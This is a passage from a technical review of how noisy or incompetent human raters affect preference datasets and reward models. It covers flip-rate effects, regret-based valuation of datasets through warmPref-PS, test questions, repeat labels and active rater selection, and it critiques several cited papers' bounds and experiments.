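Gao and colleagues also tried removing every pair for which the Bradley–Terry model gave the better answer less than an 80% chance. That removed over half of the data but improved the results when errors were concentrated on close pairs. It didn't help with random flips, because the remaining pairs had the same flip rate as before. The filter relied on the same large reward model that defined the right answers, so a developer with a less accurate filter should expect a smaller improvement.

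Removing close pairs helped even though their labels carry the most information about the gap. A reward model has to learn how much each feature of an answer matters, and two nearly identical answers reveal little about that. If answers differ by $d$ units of a single feature with weight θ, a label's information about θ is $d^2\sigma'(\theta d)$. This has the same form as the deliberateness formula and also peaks where the better answer gets 92% of the votes.

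Im and Li prove that if the two kinds of example in a dataset are tightly clustered and well separated in the model's internal representation, the error stays near zero until the flip rate $\varepsilon$ gets close to one half. For poorly separated examples, the number of labels needed to stay robust grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. They say the result also holds with the average flip rate if every label has its own rate. Using the average corresponds to $(\overline{b})^2$, the value of a label when a developer treats all raters alike.

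They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements, raising the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of five points, with ten runs at each rate. The first set was about willingness to make acausal trades (deals between parties who can't communicate), and the second was about a desire to remove safety precautions. The average representations of the two kinds of example were 18.3 apart in the first set and 5.1 in the second. With DPO and two other losses, accuracy dropped at a higher flip rate on the first set than on the second. The proof covers a simpler task than judging chat answers, because every example has the same two possible responses.

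*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded preferences, replaced some labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when 25% of labels were random, and to 53.2% when all were. With only two possible labels, randomizing 25% of them would flip 12.5% on average and leave each label worth 0.56 of a clean one. Random-label rates and flip rates in different papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

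Test accuracy can be a poor measure of how much wrong labels damage a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed up to half of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of the labels reversed, accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model stayed above 61% with up to 30% reversed. But the average reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one.

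Flip noise should have roughly this effect on a model that doesn't correct for it, since random flips shrink the estimated gap without reversing it. With unlimited labels, the estimated gap would halve at a flip rate of 25% on close pairs and 15% on pairs with a gap of 3. The smaller model's result falls within this range but the larger model's doesn't, though Wu interpolated the larger model's result from a few noise levels, with none between 30% and 50%.

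The smaller gaps also made the reward models worse at choosing answers. Wu had a language model generate 64 answers to each of 200 questions and let each corrupted reward model choose the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the choices. The gain over a random choice shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and vanished at 50%. Yet every corrupted model gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more candidates to choose from. The original labels used for judging are themselves far from perfect. In a separate test, 50 people agreed with HH-RLHF's labels only 56.1% of the time.

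The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on the closest pairs, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as the 44% after reversing half of all labels at random. Reversing the 30% on the clearest pairs changed 23%. Close pairs carry more information about their gaps, but that can't fully explain the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a reversed label produces a larger gradient on a clear pair than on a close one, so we might expect errors on clear pairs to do more damage.

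Real labeling errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%, and argues that complex or ambiguous questions get noisier labels. If errors are uneven, using a single flip rate for the whole dataset gives a wrong estimate of how informative many labels are, even if the average is right.

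Errors that depend on a feature of the answers can be even worse. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF after flipping labels either at random or based on answer length. The table shows the share of pairs on which the model's implied rewards favoured the right answer; guessing would score 50%. Dr. DPO is the robust variant mentioned earlier.

| Flip rate | Value of a close-pair label under random flips | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
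|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

With DPO, flipping 10% of labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise hardly mattered, but their tests included no errors of this kind. Random flips mostly cancel out over many pairs, but when flips depend on length, the model learns them as a preference. The factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ doesn't measure that harm.

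## Valuing an existing preference dataset before further learning

The effective sample size of a dataset measures how precisely its labels determine the reward gaps. A developer who plans to keep training may care more about how much the old labels will help. For example, when a chat assistant continues to learn from users' scores, old labels are valuable if they keep it from trying bad answers while it learns which ones users like. Agnihotri and colleagues designed the algorithm *warmPref-PS* (preference-warmed posterior sampling) for this situation. Their analysis leads to a different measure of a dataset's value, the reward a learner would have lost without it.

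### Regret

They treat the later learning as a *bandit*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only the reward of that action. Here the actions are $K$ possible answers. An answer's reward is the weighted sum of its features, $\langle a, \theta \rangle$, as in the model of knowledgeability, and the learner receives this reward plus random noise.

*Bayesian regret* is the reward the learner loses over $T$ rounds by not always choosing the best answer $a^*$:

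$$BR_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle a^* - a_t,\ \theta \rangle\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the answer chosen in round $t$, and the expectation averages over the possible true weights θ, the labels and the noise. The value of a dataset is the regret of a learner who starts without it minus the regret of one who starts with it.

A dataset's value for further learning can differ a lot from its effective sample size. Thousands of labels on two poor answers measure the gap between their rewards precisely but save little regret, unless those answers share features with better ones. Labels on pairs with similar rewards also matter less, even though each one carries the most information about the gap, because choosing the worse of two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1 adds only 0.1 regret per round.

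The dataset's value also depends on how noisy the later scores are. If they had no noise, a learner could find the best of ten answers by trying each once, so no dataset could save more than the losses from those ten rounds.

Agnihotri and colleagues consider two sources of later scores. One is a single user whose tastes the model should adapt to, so the same dataset is worth less for a user with unusual tastes. The other is a reward model that stands in for human raters. If the reward model was trained on the same preference dataset, its scores reproduce the raters' shared errors, and low regret would show only that the learner had found answers the reward model scores highly.

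### From labels to an informed prior

The learner starts with a normal prior distribution $\nu_0$ over the true weights. Bayes' rule combines it with the labels to give an *informed prior*:

$$\nu_1(\theta) \propto \nu_0(\theta) \int \prod_{n=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\beta \langle a_n^{+} - a_n^{-},\ \vartheta \rangle\big)\, p(\vartheta \mid \theta)\, d\vartheta$$

Here $a_n^{+}$ is the answer the rater preferred in pair $n$, $a_n^{-}$ is the other answer, and $p(\vartheta \mid \theta)$ is the distribution of the rater's perceived weights around the true ones, with standard deviation 1/λ. Weights become more probable if they make the observed labels likely. A higher β makes each label shift the prior further, and a lower λ makes the labels less informative about the true weights.

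In each round, the learner draws one set of weights at random from its current distribution and picks the answer that would be best under those weights. It then updates the distribution with the score it receives. This is *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper. The learner's chance of picking an answer equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that the answer is best. It therefore still tries doubtful answers, but less often as evidence against them accumulates.

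Suppose one of two answers is better by 1, and the learner doesn't know which. Without labels it picks the worse answer half the time, so its expected regret in the first round is 0.5. After one label from a rater with β = 1 who knows the true weights, the preferred answer has a 73% chance of being better. The learner picks that answer 73% of the time, so its expected regret falls to 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.39. One label from a rater with β = 3 would instead lower it to 0.09. Three labels from the first rater lower it only to 0.27 on average, so in this round the single label from the more deliberate rater is worth more.

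This works only if the learner's value of β is correct. If it uses β = 3 for a rater who guesses at random, its expected regret in the first round is still 0.5. But it initially assigns 95% probability to an answer that is wrong half the time, and it may need many scores to correct this.

### How many labels identify the best answer

For two answers, Agnihotri and colleagues give a formula for the number of labels that identify the better one with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$:

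$$N > \frac{\ln\left[\left(\frac{1}{\delta} - 1\right)\left(\frac{1}{\Phi} - 1\right)\right]}{\beta\Delta}$$

Here Φ is the prior probability assigned to the better answer, and Δ is the true reward gap. With an even prior, δ = 0.05 and βΔ = 1, the formula gives 2.94, implying that three labels are enough, but each label is right only 73% of the time and the majority of three only 82%.

The explanation is that the proof assumes all $N$ labels favour the same answer. Three unanimous labels give odds of about 20 to 1, or 95%, but three labels from this rater are unanimous only 41% of the time. In the other cases they split two to one, which leaves the same odds as a single label. The formula therefore gives how many more labels one answer needs than the other, not how many labels a developer should collect.

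| β × gap | Labels according to the formula | How often their majority is right | Labels needed for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 82% | 11 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 65% | About 270 |

In the last row, all 15 labels would favour the better answer only about once in 8,000 datasets.

The mistake also makes competence look less important than it is. In the formula, halving β doubles the number of labels needed, but on close pairs the number actually quadruples, consistent with the earlier result that the information in a label is proportional to β².

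The formula also assumes that λ is infinite, which means the rater knows the true weights. For a rater with λ = 1 in the earlier example about the South African president, no number of labels brings the chance of error below 24%.

For $K$ answers, Agnihotri and colleagues prove a theorem that requires

$$N > \frac{\ln K + (m - 1)\ln\ln K}{\mu^2 \delta}$$

labels, where μ is the probability of drawing the answer that appears least often. The number $m$ is how many labels the hardest pair needs, which they take from the two-answer formula with a stricter limit on errors. The theorem therefore inherits the assumption of unanimous labels. The rest of the proof is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon $m$ times. Here the coupons are the pairs of answers.

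With ten answers drawn equally often, δ = 0.05, an even prior and βΔ = 1 for the hardest pair, $m$ is 9 and the theorem requires about 18,000 labels. With perfectly deliberate raters, one label per pair is enough, but the theorem still requires about 4,600 labels. Better raters reduce how often each pair must appear, but every pair must still appear at least once.

However, that lower limit is much too high. About 340 randomly drawn labels would cover all 45 pairs with 95% probability. The theorem requires far more, mostly because its proof uses Markov's inequality, which is very loose here. The theorem also treats every pair separately, even though a label on one pair carries information about others because the rewards depend on shared features. It is more useful for showing that both coverage and competence matter than for planning how many labels to buy.

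### Bounding the regret

A dataset can reduce regret by ruling out most of the bad answers, even if it doesn't identify the best one.

A regret bound can reflect that saving only if it depends on the prior. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) cites a bound of $5\sqrt{TK\ln T}$ that holds for posterior sampling under every prior. This bound is the same with or without labels, so every dataset would have a value of zero if we measured its value by how much it lowers the bound.

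*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) gives a bound that depends on the entropy of the best answer, a measure of the learner's uncertainty about which answer is best. The entropy is ln 10 = 2.3 if ten answers are equally likely to be the best, and 0 if the learner already knows which is best. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) applies this to expert data, measuring their value by how much they reduce the entropy. It also shows that this value is limited, because even unlimited data rule out only the hypotheses that predict data different from those observed, and the remaining hypotheses keep their original relative probabilities.

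Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, object that entropy alone captures too little of the benefit. If labels rule out five of ten equally likely answers, the entropy falls from 2.3 to 1.6, and the bound falls by only 16%. But the learner also has fewer answers left to explore. They therefore define a set of candidate answers that depends on the data and contains the best answer with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. If its average size is $u$, then

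$$BR_T \le \sqrt{T u \left(\ln u + \delta \ln \frac{K}{\delta}\right)} + C\,T\,\delta$$

where $C$ limits the expected difference between the highest and lowest reward. The last term covers the cases in which the set misses the best answer. Halving the candidates from ten to five with δ close to zero now lowers the bound by 41%.

Agnihotri and colleagues apply this result to labels. Their set contains every answer the rater preferred at least once, plus any answer that never appeared in a pair. It excludes the best answer only if that answer lost every comparison, which quickly becomes unlikely as the number of comparisons grows. With βΔ = 1, the best answer loses all of four comparisons 0.5% of the time.

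They also claim that the set becomes small as β grows, but this can't be right. Their upper bound on its average size falls towards $2/T$, which is less than one answer. Suppose a perfect rater labels 20 random pairs drawn from ten answers. Any answer that wins a comparison enters the set, so the second-best answer enters once it beats the third-best. On average, the set ends up with about seven of the ten answers, and with more labels it grows to nine, since only the worst answer never wins.

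The construction resembles one by Hao and colleagues, which works in their setting because they study demonstrations. Their expert chooses from all $K$ actions at once, and the set contains every action the expert took. A perfect expert always takes the best action, so the set has one member. A rater who sees only two answers often has to prefer a mediocre one to a worse one, so even a perfect rater's set can include mediocre answers.

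If the rater were perfect, a better set would contain only the answers that never lost a comparison. Agnihotri and colleagues use this set elsewhere in their proofs. After the same 20 labels, this set has about three members. For ten answers and 100 rounds, the bound is 48 without data, about 38 using the answers that won at least once, and about 17 using the answers that never lost. Real raters may mistakenly choose another answer over the best one, so a workable set would have to include answers with a few losses.

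Even if the published bound is correct, it is of little use for understanding the experiments. At their default settings, the main-text version is about 60, which is worse than having no data. The appendix uses a different formula for the size of the set, which lowers the bound to about 26.

The learner never uses the set, so the mistake doesn't affect how warmPref-PS chooses answers. But the proof doesn't establish that regret becomes negligible when the dataset is large and the rater is nearly perfect. The claim is still plausible, because unlimited accurate labels on every pair would reveal the best answer.

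### The practical version

The informed prior has no closed form, so sampling from it exactly is hard. Agnihotri and colleagues instead search for the true and perceived weights that minimise the sum of three losses, after adding random noise to each. The first loss compares the scores received so far with the predicted rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s} \big(R_s - \langle a_s, \theta \rangle\big)^2$$

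The second is the usual loss for preferences, but applied to the rater's perceived weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\sum_{n} \ln \sigma\big(\beta \langle a_n^{+} - a_n^{-},\ \vartheta \rangle\big)$$

The third links the perceived weights to the true ones and keeps the true ones close to the prior, which has mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_3 = \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\lVert \theta - \vartheta \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}(\theta - \mu_0)^{\top} \Sigma_0^{-1} (\theta - \mu_0)$$

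The labels affect the estimate of the true weights only through the first part of $\mathcal{L}_3$. At λ = 100, the rater's weights can barely differ from the true ones, so the labels are treated almost as if the rater knew the true weights. At λ = 0.1, the labels determine the estimate of what the rater believes but hardly affect the estimate of the true weights.

The algorithm imitates random draws from the learner's distribution by adding noise to the scores and prior terms in every round and keeping each label with probability one half. The minimum therefore changes from round to round, and each solution serves as one draw. When β and λ are known, the problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the minimum. The losses don't involve a list of answers, so the method also works with infinitely many possible answers.

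Keeping each label half the time makes the labels count, on average, only half as much as they should relative to the scores and the prior. Hao and colleagues avoid this by using random weights with an average of 1 instead. An implementer should check the sign of the logarithm in the printed formula for $\mathcal{L}_2$ against the derivation in the appendix, because the printed sign is wrong in the version with noise.

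For a dataset with $M$ raters, Agnihotri and colleagues propose giving each rater separate perceived weights, with a copy of $\mathcal{L}_2$ and of the first part of $\mathcal{L}_3$ for each:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left[-\sum_{n \in D_k} \ln \sigma\big(\beta_k \langle a_n^{+} - a_n^{-},\ \vartheta_k \rangle\big) + \frac{\lambda_k^2}{2}\lVert \theta - \vartheta_k \rVert^2\right]$$

where $D_k$ is the set of pairs that rater $k$ labelled. $\mathcal{L}_1$ stays the same.

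Without this extension, a developer who fitted the 40,000 labels from 200 raters in the earlier example as if they came from a single rater with λ = 4 would value them at no more than 64 perfect labels about one feature weight, instead of about 9,700. But using separate perceived weights for each rater assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so the formula will overvalue their labels if most of them share a liking for long answers. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report an experiment with several raters.

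### Experiments with simulated raters

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the practical version on synthetic data. The default setup had ten answers with four features each, 20 labels from a rater with β = 10 and λ = 100, and 100 rounds of later learning, and they averaged the results over five runs. They compared this version with posterior sampling that ignores the labels, a standard variant called LinTS, and a hybrid that trains on the labels using DPO and then picks a random answer in 16% of rounds.

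The regret of warmPref-PS fell as β, λ or the number of labels increased. With a rater described as mediocre (β = 5), as few as five labels lowered regret by 25–50%. In another test, which varied the number of features and how similar the answers were, its regret was 44–46% lower than with posterior sampling alone and 39–42% lower than with LinTS.

Five labels can help that much because the simulated problem has only four weights to learn, so each label provides information about all ten answers. The quality of a chat answer depends on many more features, so five labels would provide much less information about it.

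Whether a rater is "mediocre" also depends on the size of the gap between the two answers. A rater with β = 5 picks the better answer 99.3% of the time when the gap is 1 and 73% when it is 0.2. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how often their simulated rater was right, so we can't tell whether this rater resembles the crowd workers who label real datasets.

It is also unclear which settings produced the headline saving. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a doctoral thesis, repeats the range of 25–50% and the default of 20 labels and five runs, but gives the other defaults as 50 answers, six features and 300 rounds. We wouldn't expect the same saving in a problem that much larger.

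Hao and colleagues tested more directly whether modelling competence helps. Each of their demonstrations records the action an expert took and the reward it earned. One learner used only the rewards, as if the expert had acted at random. Another also took into account that a competent expert tends to choose good actions. In 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, with ten demonstrations, the first learner did only slightly better than one without any data, while the second had much lower regret, and its advantage grew with β. Preference labels come without rewards, so a learner that assumes the rater chooses at random (β = 0) learns nothing from them.

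### When nobody knows the rater's competence

The theory assumes β and λ are known. In the experiments, warmPref-PS did worse with wrong values but still had lower regret than the methods it was compared with. It also had lower regret than those methods when the simulated rater always picked the answer with the higher perceived reward instead of following the Bradley–Terry model. The raters in these tests were highly competent, with β = 10 or λ = 1,000. Trusting an incompetent rater is more dangerous, because the labels then steer the learner towards answers that may well be bad.

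Agnihotri and colleagues also tried estimating β from the old labels. One of their two methods, taken from Hao and colleagues, sets β to a constant divided by the entropy of the actions in the dataset. This makes sense for demonstrations, because a deliberate expert keeps taking the same few actions. The more randomly an expert acts, the more their choices spread over all the actions, which raises the entropy and lowers the estimated β.

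In a preference dataset, someone other than the rater chose the pairs. If the developer draws each of ten answers equally often, the entropy of the answers in the dataset is about 2.3 nats whether the rater is perfect or guessing. The estimate of β therefore depends on how the developer built the pairs and not on the rater.

Counting only the preferred answers would help a little. A rater who guesses prefers all ten answers equally often, which gives an entropy of 2.30. A perfect rater prefers the best answer in 19% of random pairs and the worst in 1% (when it is paired with itself), which gives an entropy of 2.11. The estimated β would differ by only 9% between the worst and the best possible rater. With 20 labels, chance alone typically moves the entropy by about 0.1, so even that difference would be hard to detect.

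The other method chooses the β that makes the labels most probable. Hao and colleagues can do this because the recorded rewards let them estimate the weights separately. A preference dataset has no recorded rewards, so the scale of β has to come from the prior. Scores received during later learning could correct a wrong scale, because they measure the gaps directly, but the learner would have to keep updating β during that learning. Agnihotri and colleagues instead estimate β separately and substitute the estimate into the loss, because treating β as unknown would make the loss non-convex.

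In their experiment, both methods of estimating β led to higher regret than using the true β, but lower regret than ignoring the labels. The entropy method requires a developer to choose a constant, and it may have worked because that constant happened to give a reasonable β for this rater. The same constant would then fail for another rater.

Knowledgeability is even harder to estimate. Hao and colleagues call λ "not quite 'estimable'", because even a developer who knew an expert's perceived weights and the true weights would have only one draw from that expert. They argue that a rough value is often enough. A dataset with hundreds of raters would provide hundreds of draws, so a developer might be able to estimate a typical λ if each rater gave enough labels and the raters shared no bias.

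### When the later feedback is also preferences

After the first dataset, many developers receive more comparisons rather than numerical scores. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same β and λ but lets the rater compare whole sequences of actions, such as two multi-turn conversations. In each episode, its algorithm, *PSPL*, draws two sets of weights and computes the best behaviour under each, and the rater then chooses the better of the two resulting sequences.

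They also measure *simple regret*, rather than the cumulative regret used for warmPref-PS. Simple regret is how far the final policy falls short of the best one, regardless of mistakes made along the way. It suits a developer who trains a model privately and then releases it. Cumulative regret suits an assistant that learns while people are using it, because its bad answers reach users.

The bound on simple regret depends on the old dataset through a limit on the shortfall of a policy learned from the old labels alone, and the probability that the true shortfall exceeds that limit. If a better dataset halves the limit and quarters the probability, the bound falls by half. Without the better dataset, the developer would need about four times as many episodes to halve the bound. Measuring a dataset's value in episodes of feedback saved is more practical than measuring it in lost reward, since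 a developer usually knows what another episode costs.

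## Choosing raters, test questions and repeat labels

Besides weighting the labels already collected, a developer who is still buying labels can test the raters, ask several of them about the same pair, stop hiring some of them, and choose who sees which pair. Most of these measures use money that could have bought ordinary labels, so the developer has to decide how much to spend on learning about the raters.

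### Test questions

The most direct way to measure competence is to mix in test questions, whose right answers the developer already knows. Suppose the developer wants to tell raters who are right 80% of the time from raters who are right 60% of the time. A right answer is 1.33 times as likely to come from the better rater, and a wrong answer is twice as likely to come from the worse one, so a score above about 71% points to the better rater. A rater with accuracy $p$ gets at least $m$ of $n$ questions right with probability

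$$\sum_{j=m}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

In the table, the pass mark is the lowest score that favours the better rater.

| Test questions | Pass mark | 80% raters who fail | 60% raters who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 26% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 32% | 17% |
| 20 | 15 | 20% | 13% |
| 50 | 36 | 6% | 5% |
| 100 | 71 | 1% | 1% |

It therefore takes about 50 questions to make both errors rare. The developer can reduce this to about 30 on average by stopping early. To do this, the developer starts with even odds, multiplies the odds by 1.33 after each right answer and halves them after each wrong one, and stops once the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction.

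The developer already knows which answer to a test question is better, so raters' labels on it add no information about the answers. Giving 50 test questions to each of the 6,400 raters behind HelpSteer3-Preference would take 320,000 labels, which is more than the dataset itself contains, since its 40,476 pairs have at most about 200,000 labels in total.

Fewer questions are enough if the developer only wants to weight the raters. In the earlier pool, where half the labels come from raters with $b = 0.8$ and half from raters with $b = 0.2$, five test questions per rater raised the value of the labels by 15%, and twenty raised it by 26%. Spending the same money on ordinary labels would raise the value in proportion to the number of labels added. Five test questions are therefore a better use of the money only if each rater gives more than about 33 ordinary labels, and twenty only if each gives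 more than about 77. MultiPref's raters gave about 184 labels each, well above both thresholds, while HelpSteer3-Preference's gave 19 to 32, below both.

Someone reliable also has to write the test questions or check their answers. Reusing questions spreads that work over many raters but makes the questions easier to recognise, and a pair with one blatantly wrong answer may stand out even the first time it is used. Suppose a rater guesses on ordinary pairs but recognises half of the test questions and gets those right. This rater would score 75% on average and pass the 50-question test about three times in four. The developer would then give weight to the rater's labels on ordinary pairs, even though they carry no information.

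*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a less conspicuous test for chat users, who are not under contract. Two models with a known gap in performance answer the same question, and a preference for the stronger model's answer counts as a sign of competence. If the stronger model's answer is better in 80% of pairs, a user who is right 90% of the time will choose it 74% of the time, and a user who guesses will choose it 50% of the time. The first user's measured advantage over guessing shrinks from 0.8 to 0.48, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many pairs as with test questions whose correct answers are known. However, the labels from this test can also be used to train the model. Users who simply prefer longer answers will also pass if the stronger model writes longer ones.

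### A second label or a new pair

With a fixed budget, labeling new pairs usually provides more information about the rewards than relabeling old ones. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with 100 items and 4,000 labels, Crowd-BT ordered 95.5% of item pairs correctly when every label was on a different pair. It ordered 89.4% correctly with ten labels on each of 400 pairs, and 81.0% with twenty labels on each of 200 pairs.

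Developers lose information if they reduce repeat labels to a majority verdict. On a close pair, the majority verdict of three equally competent raters carries 2.25 times as much information about the gap between the two options as one label does, while the three labels kept separate carry three times as much.

Repeat labels are a better use of money than new pairs when a new pair costs much more than a label, for instance when an expert has to write the question. They also help when a model trains on the same data several times and could memorise a single wrong label. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time. The developer can get exactly the same verdicts with an average of 2.32 labels per pair instead of 3 by asking for a third label only when the first two disagree. The third raters then see only contested pairs, so their raw agreement rates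 will look worse than those of equally competent raters who label first or second.

When each answer appears in only one pair, estimating competence without a reward model also requires giving some pairs to more than one rater. Otherwise, the labels don't distinguish a careful rater from a guesser, because both pick the left-hand answer about half the time when the answers are in shuffled order.

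Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove that the ratio of two raters' deliberateness, β, can be calculated from how often each picks the better option in the same pair. If a rater picks the better option with probability $P$, then $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$ equals β times the reward gap, so dividing one rater's value by the other's cancels the unknown gap. A rater who picks the better option 88% of the time is twice as deliberate as one who picks it 73% of the time. In 100 simulations with two raters, at β = 0.01 and β = 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Freedman and colleagues call the estimates accurate.

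The method needs the probability that each rater prefers one item in a pair to the other. To estimate it, each rater would have to judge the same pair many times, but people remember their answers. With real raters, a developer would do better to spread the overlap between raters over many pairs and fit a common reward scale, as Crowd-BT does. Labels on shared pairs still help train the model, so overlap costs less than test questions.

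### Dropping a rater or giving them less weight

A weak rater's labels, once paid for, are worth keeping at a low weight as long as the rater beats guessing and errs independently of the others, but the benefit over dropping them can be small. In the pool with $b = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, a label is worth 0.34 of a perfect one on average with the best weights, 0.32 if the developer drops the weaker half, and 0.25 if all labels count equally. Dropping the weaker half therefore achieves most of the gain over equal weights, and the developer only needs to know roughly which raters are in it.

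However, dropping merely mediocre raters does harm. If half the labels come from raters who are right 90% of the time, dropping the other half is better than weighting all labels equally only if the other raters are right less than about 67% of the time.

The calculation changes when the developer buys more labels, because a weak rater's label may cost as much as a good rater's. If the developer can find enough raters with $b = 0.8$ and buys only from them, each new label is worth 0.64 of a perfect one.

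The image-compression data from Aczel and colleagues allow a rough comparison between dropping raters and down-weighting them. Adding the unscreened raters to the screened ones lowered agreement on the top item from 98.9% to 75.1% when all raters counted equally, but only from 99.8% to 99.3% with BBQ. Down-weighting prevented nearly all of this loss, but the extra labels didn't make the choice of top item more stable. Aczel and colleagues also found that BBQ needs several raters and several comparisons from each to distinguish good raters from bad ones. A developer with little data per rater may have to rely on screening.

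### Crowd-BT's choice of rater and pair

Chen and colleagues let an algorithm choose every label as it goes along. It keeps a normal distribution for each item's reward and a Beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) for each rater's weight η. Before each purchase, it scores every combination of items $i$ and $j$ and rater $k$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(r_i) + D(r_j) + \gamma\, D(\eta_k)\big]$$

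Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the label would change the belief about that quantity. The expectation averages over the two possible verdicts. The algorithm requests the label with the highest score, updates the beliefs and repeats. With 100 items and 100 raters, it has to score 495,000 combinations of a rater and a pair of items each time, though each update is quick.

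The update gives more influence to raters already estimated to be reliable. When two items have equal estimated rewards, a label from a perfect rater raises the winner's estimate by 0.5 times the variance of the belief about its reward. The multiplier is 0.3 for a rater with an expected η of 0.8 and zero for a guesser.

The constant γ sets how much weight the algorithm gives to learning about raters relative to learning about items. The score is the ordinary information gain at γ = 1, and it leaves out what a label would reveal about the rater at γ = 0. In simulations with an average η of 0.67, accuracy at γ = 0 rose quickly but later fell, because the algorithm had given many pairs to bad raters without checking them. At γ = 30, it used the first few hundred labels mostly to check raters. When nearly all raters were good, γ = 0 or γ = 1 worked best.

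Chen and colleagues suggest γ = 5 for a small budget and γ = 10 for a large one. The developer can also start with a high γ and halve it after each quarter of the budget, since they know least about the raters at the beginning.

They also tested the algorithm on their reading-difficulty data. The table shows how many labels it needed to reach a given share of the best accuracy, 68.4%.

| Share of the best accuracy | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Random choice |
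|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

Chen and colleagues highlight that 400 labels, about 3% of the full 12,728, gave 90% of the best accuracy. That is only about 63% of the possible improvement over a random ordering, which would already get half the pairs right. The last row is more useful because it shows that active choice with γ = 5 needed about a fifth as many labels as random choice to reach 98%. Checking raters helped only at this level, where γ = 5 did better than γ = 0.

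This saving may be smaller in practice, because the highest-scoring rater may not be available when needed. The criterion also assumes that items recur. For chat answers that appear only once, the developer would need a reward model that also estimates the uncertainty in its predictions.

### Why a less deliberate rater can be more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that asking the most deliberate rater available, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman's algorithm did, can be the wrong choice. Suppose a developer knows that answer A is better than answer B, but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. A rater with β = 10 almost always picks A in both cases. A rater with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% if it is 2. If this rater picks B, the probability that the gap is 0.5 rises from 50% to 76%.

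The size of the gap between two options' values matters when a decision involves a trade-off. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a student finds applied papers most relevant, then benchmark papers, then theory papers. One conference has mostly applied papers and some theory, and another has mostly benchmark papers. If an applied paper is worth 8 to the student and a benchmark paper 5, the first conference is better. If the applied paper is worth 6, the second is better, even though the student still ranks the three kinds of paper in the same order.

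Barnett and colleagues' algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights of an item's features. For each available rater, it calculates how far the distribution would be from the truth after one more label from that rater, averaged over the possible weights and verdicts. It then asks the rater whose label would give the lowest expected error. In a test, 21 simulated raters, with β from 0 to 4, compared restaurants with three features. Over 100 labels, the algorithm learned the weights more accurately than it would have by always asking the most deliberate rater, always asking the rater with β = 1, or choosing raters at random. It asked highly deliberate raters first, to learn which restaurants were better, and then less deliberate ones, to learn by how much.

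The result depends on the scale of the gaps. Feature weights ran from −10 to 10, and scores for cleanliness and spiciness ran from 1 to 10. Two restaurants that differ by 3 points on a feature with a weight of 5 have a gap of 15, at which even a rater with β = 1 almost never makes a mistake. The algorithm drew its pairs at random, but a developer who can choose the pairs could show deliberate raters pairs with smaller gaps.

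The advantage also requires that raters make mistakes less often as the gap grows. A rater who flips labels at a fixed rate is always less informative than an otherwise identical rater who flips fewer.

Barnett and colleagues' method looks only one label ahead and treats every label as free. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm, *Active Teacher Selection*, also chooses when to request a label. At each step, it simulates possible futures to decide whether to act on what it has learned or pay for another label. On 20 simulated versions of the conference problem, it earned more than methods that requested labels on a fixed schedule, and learned the relevance scores more accurately. A version that chose when to request a label but was given a rater picked at random usually failed to identify the best conference.

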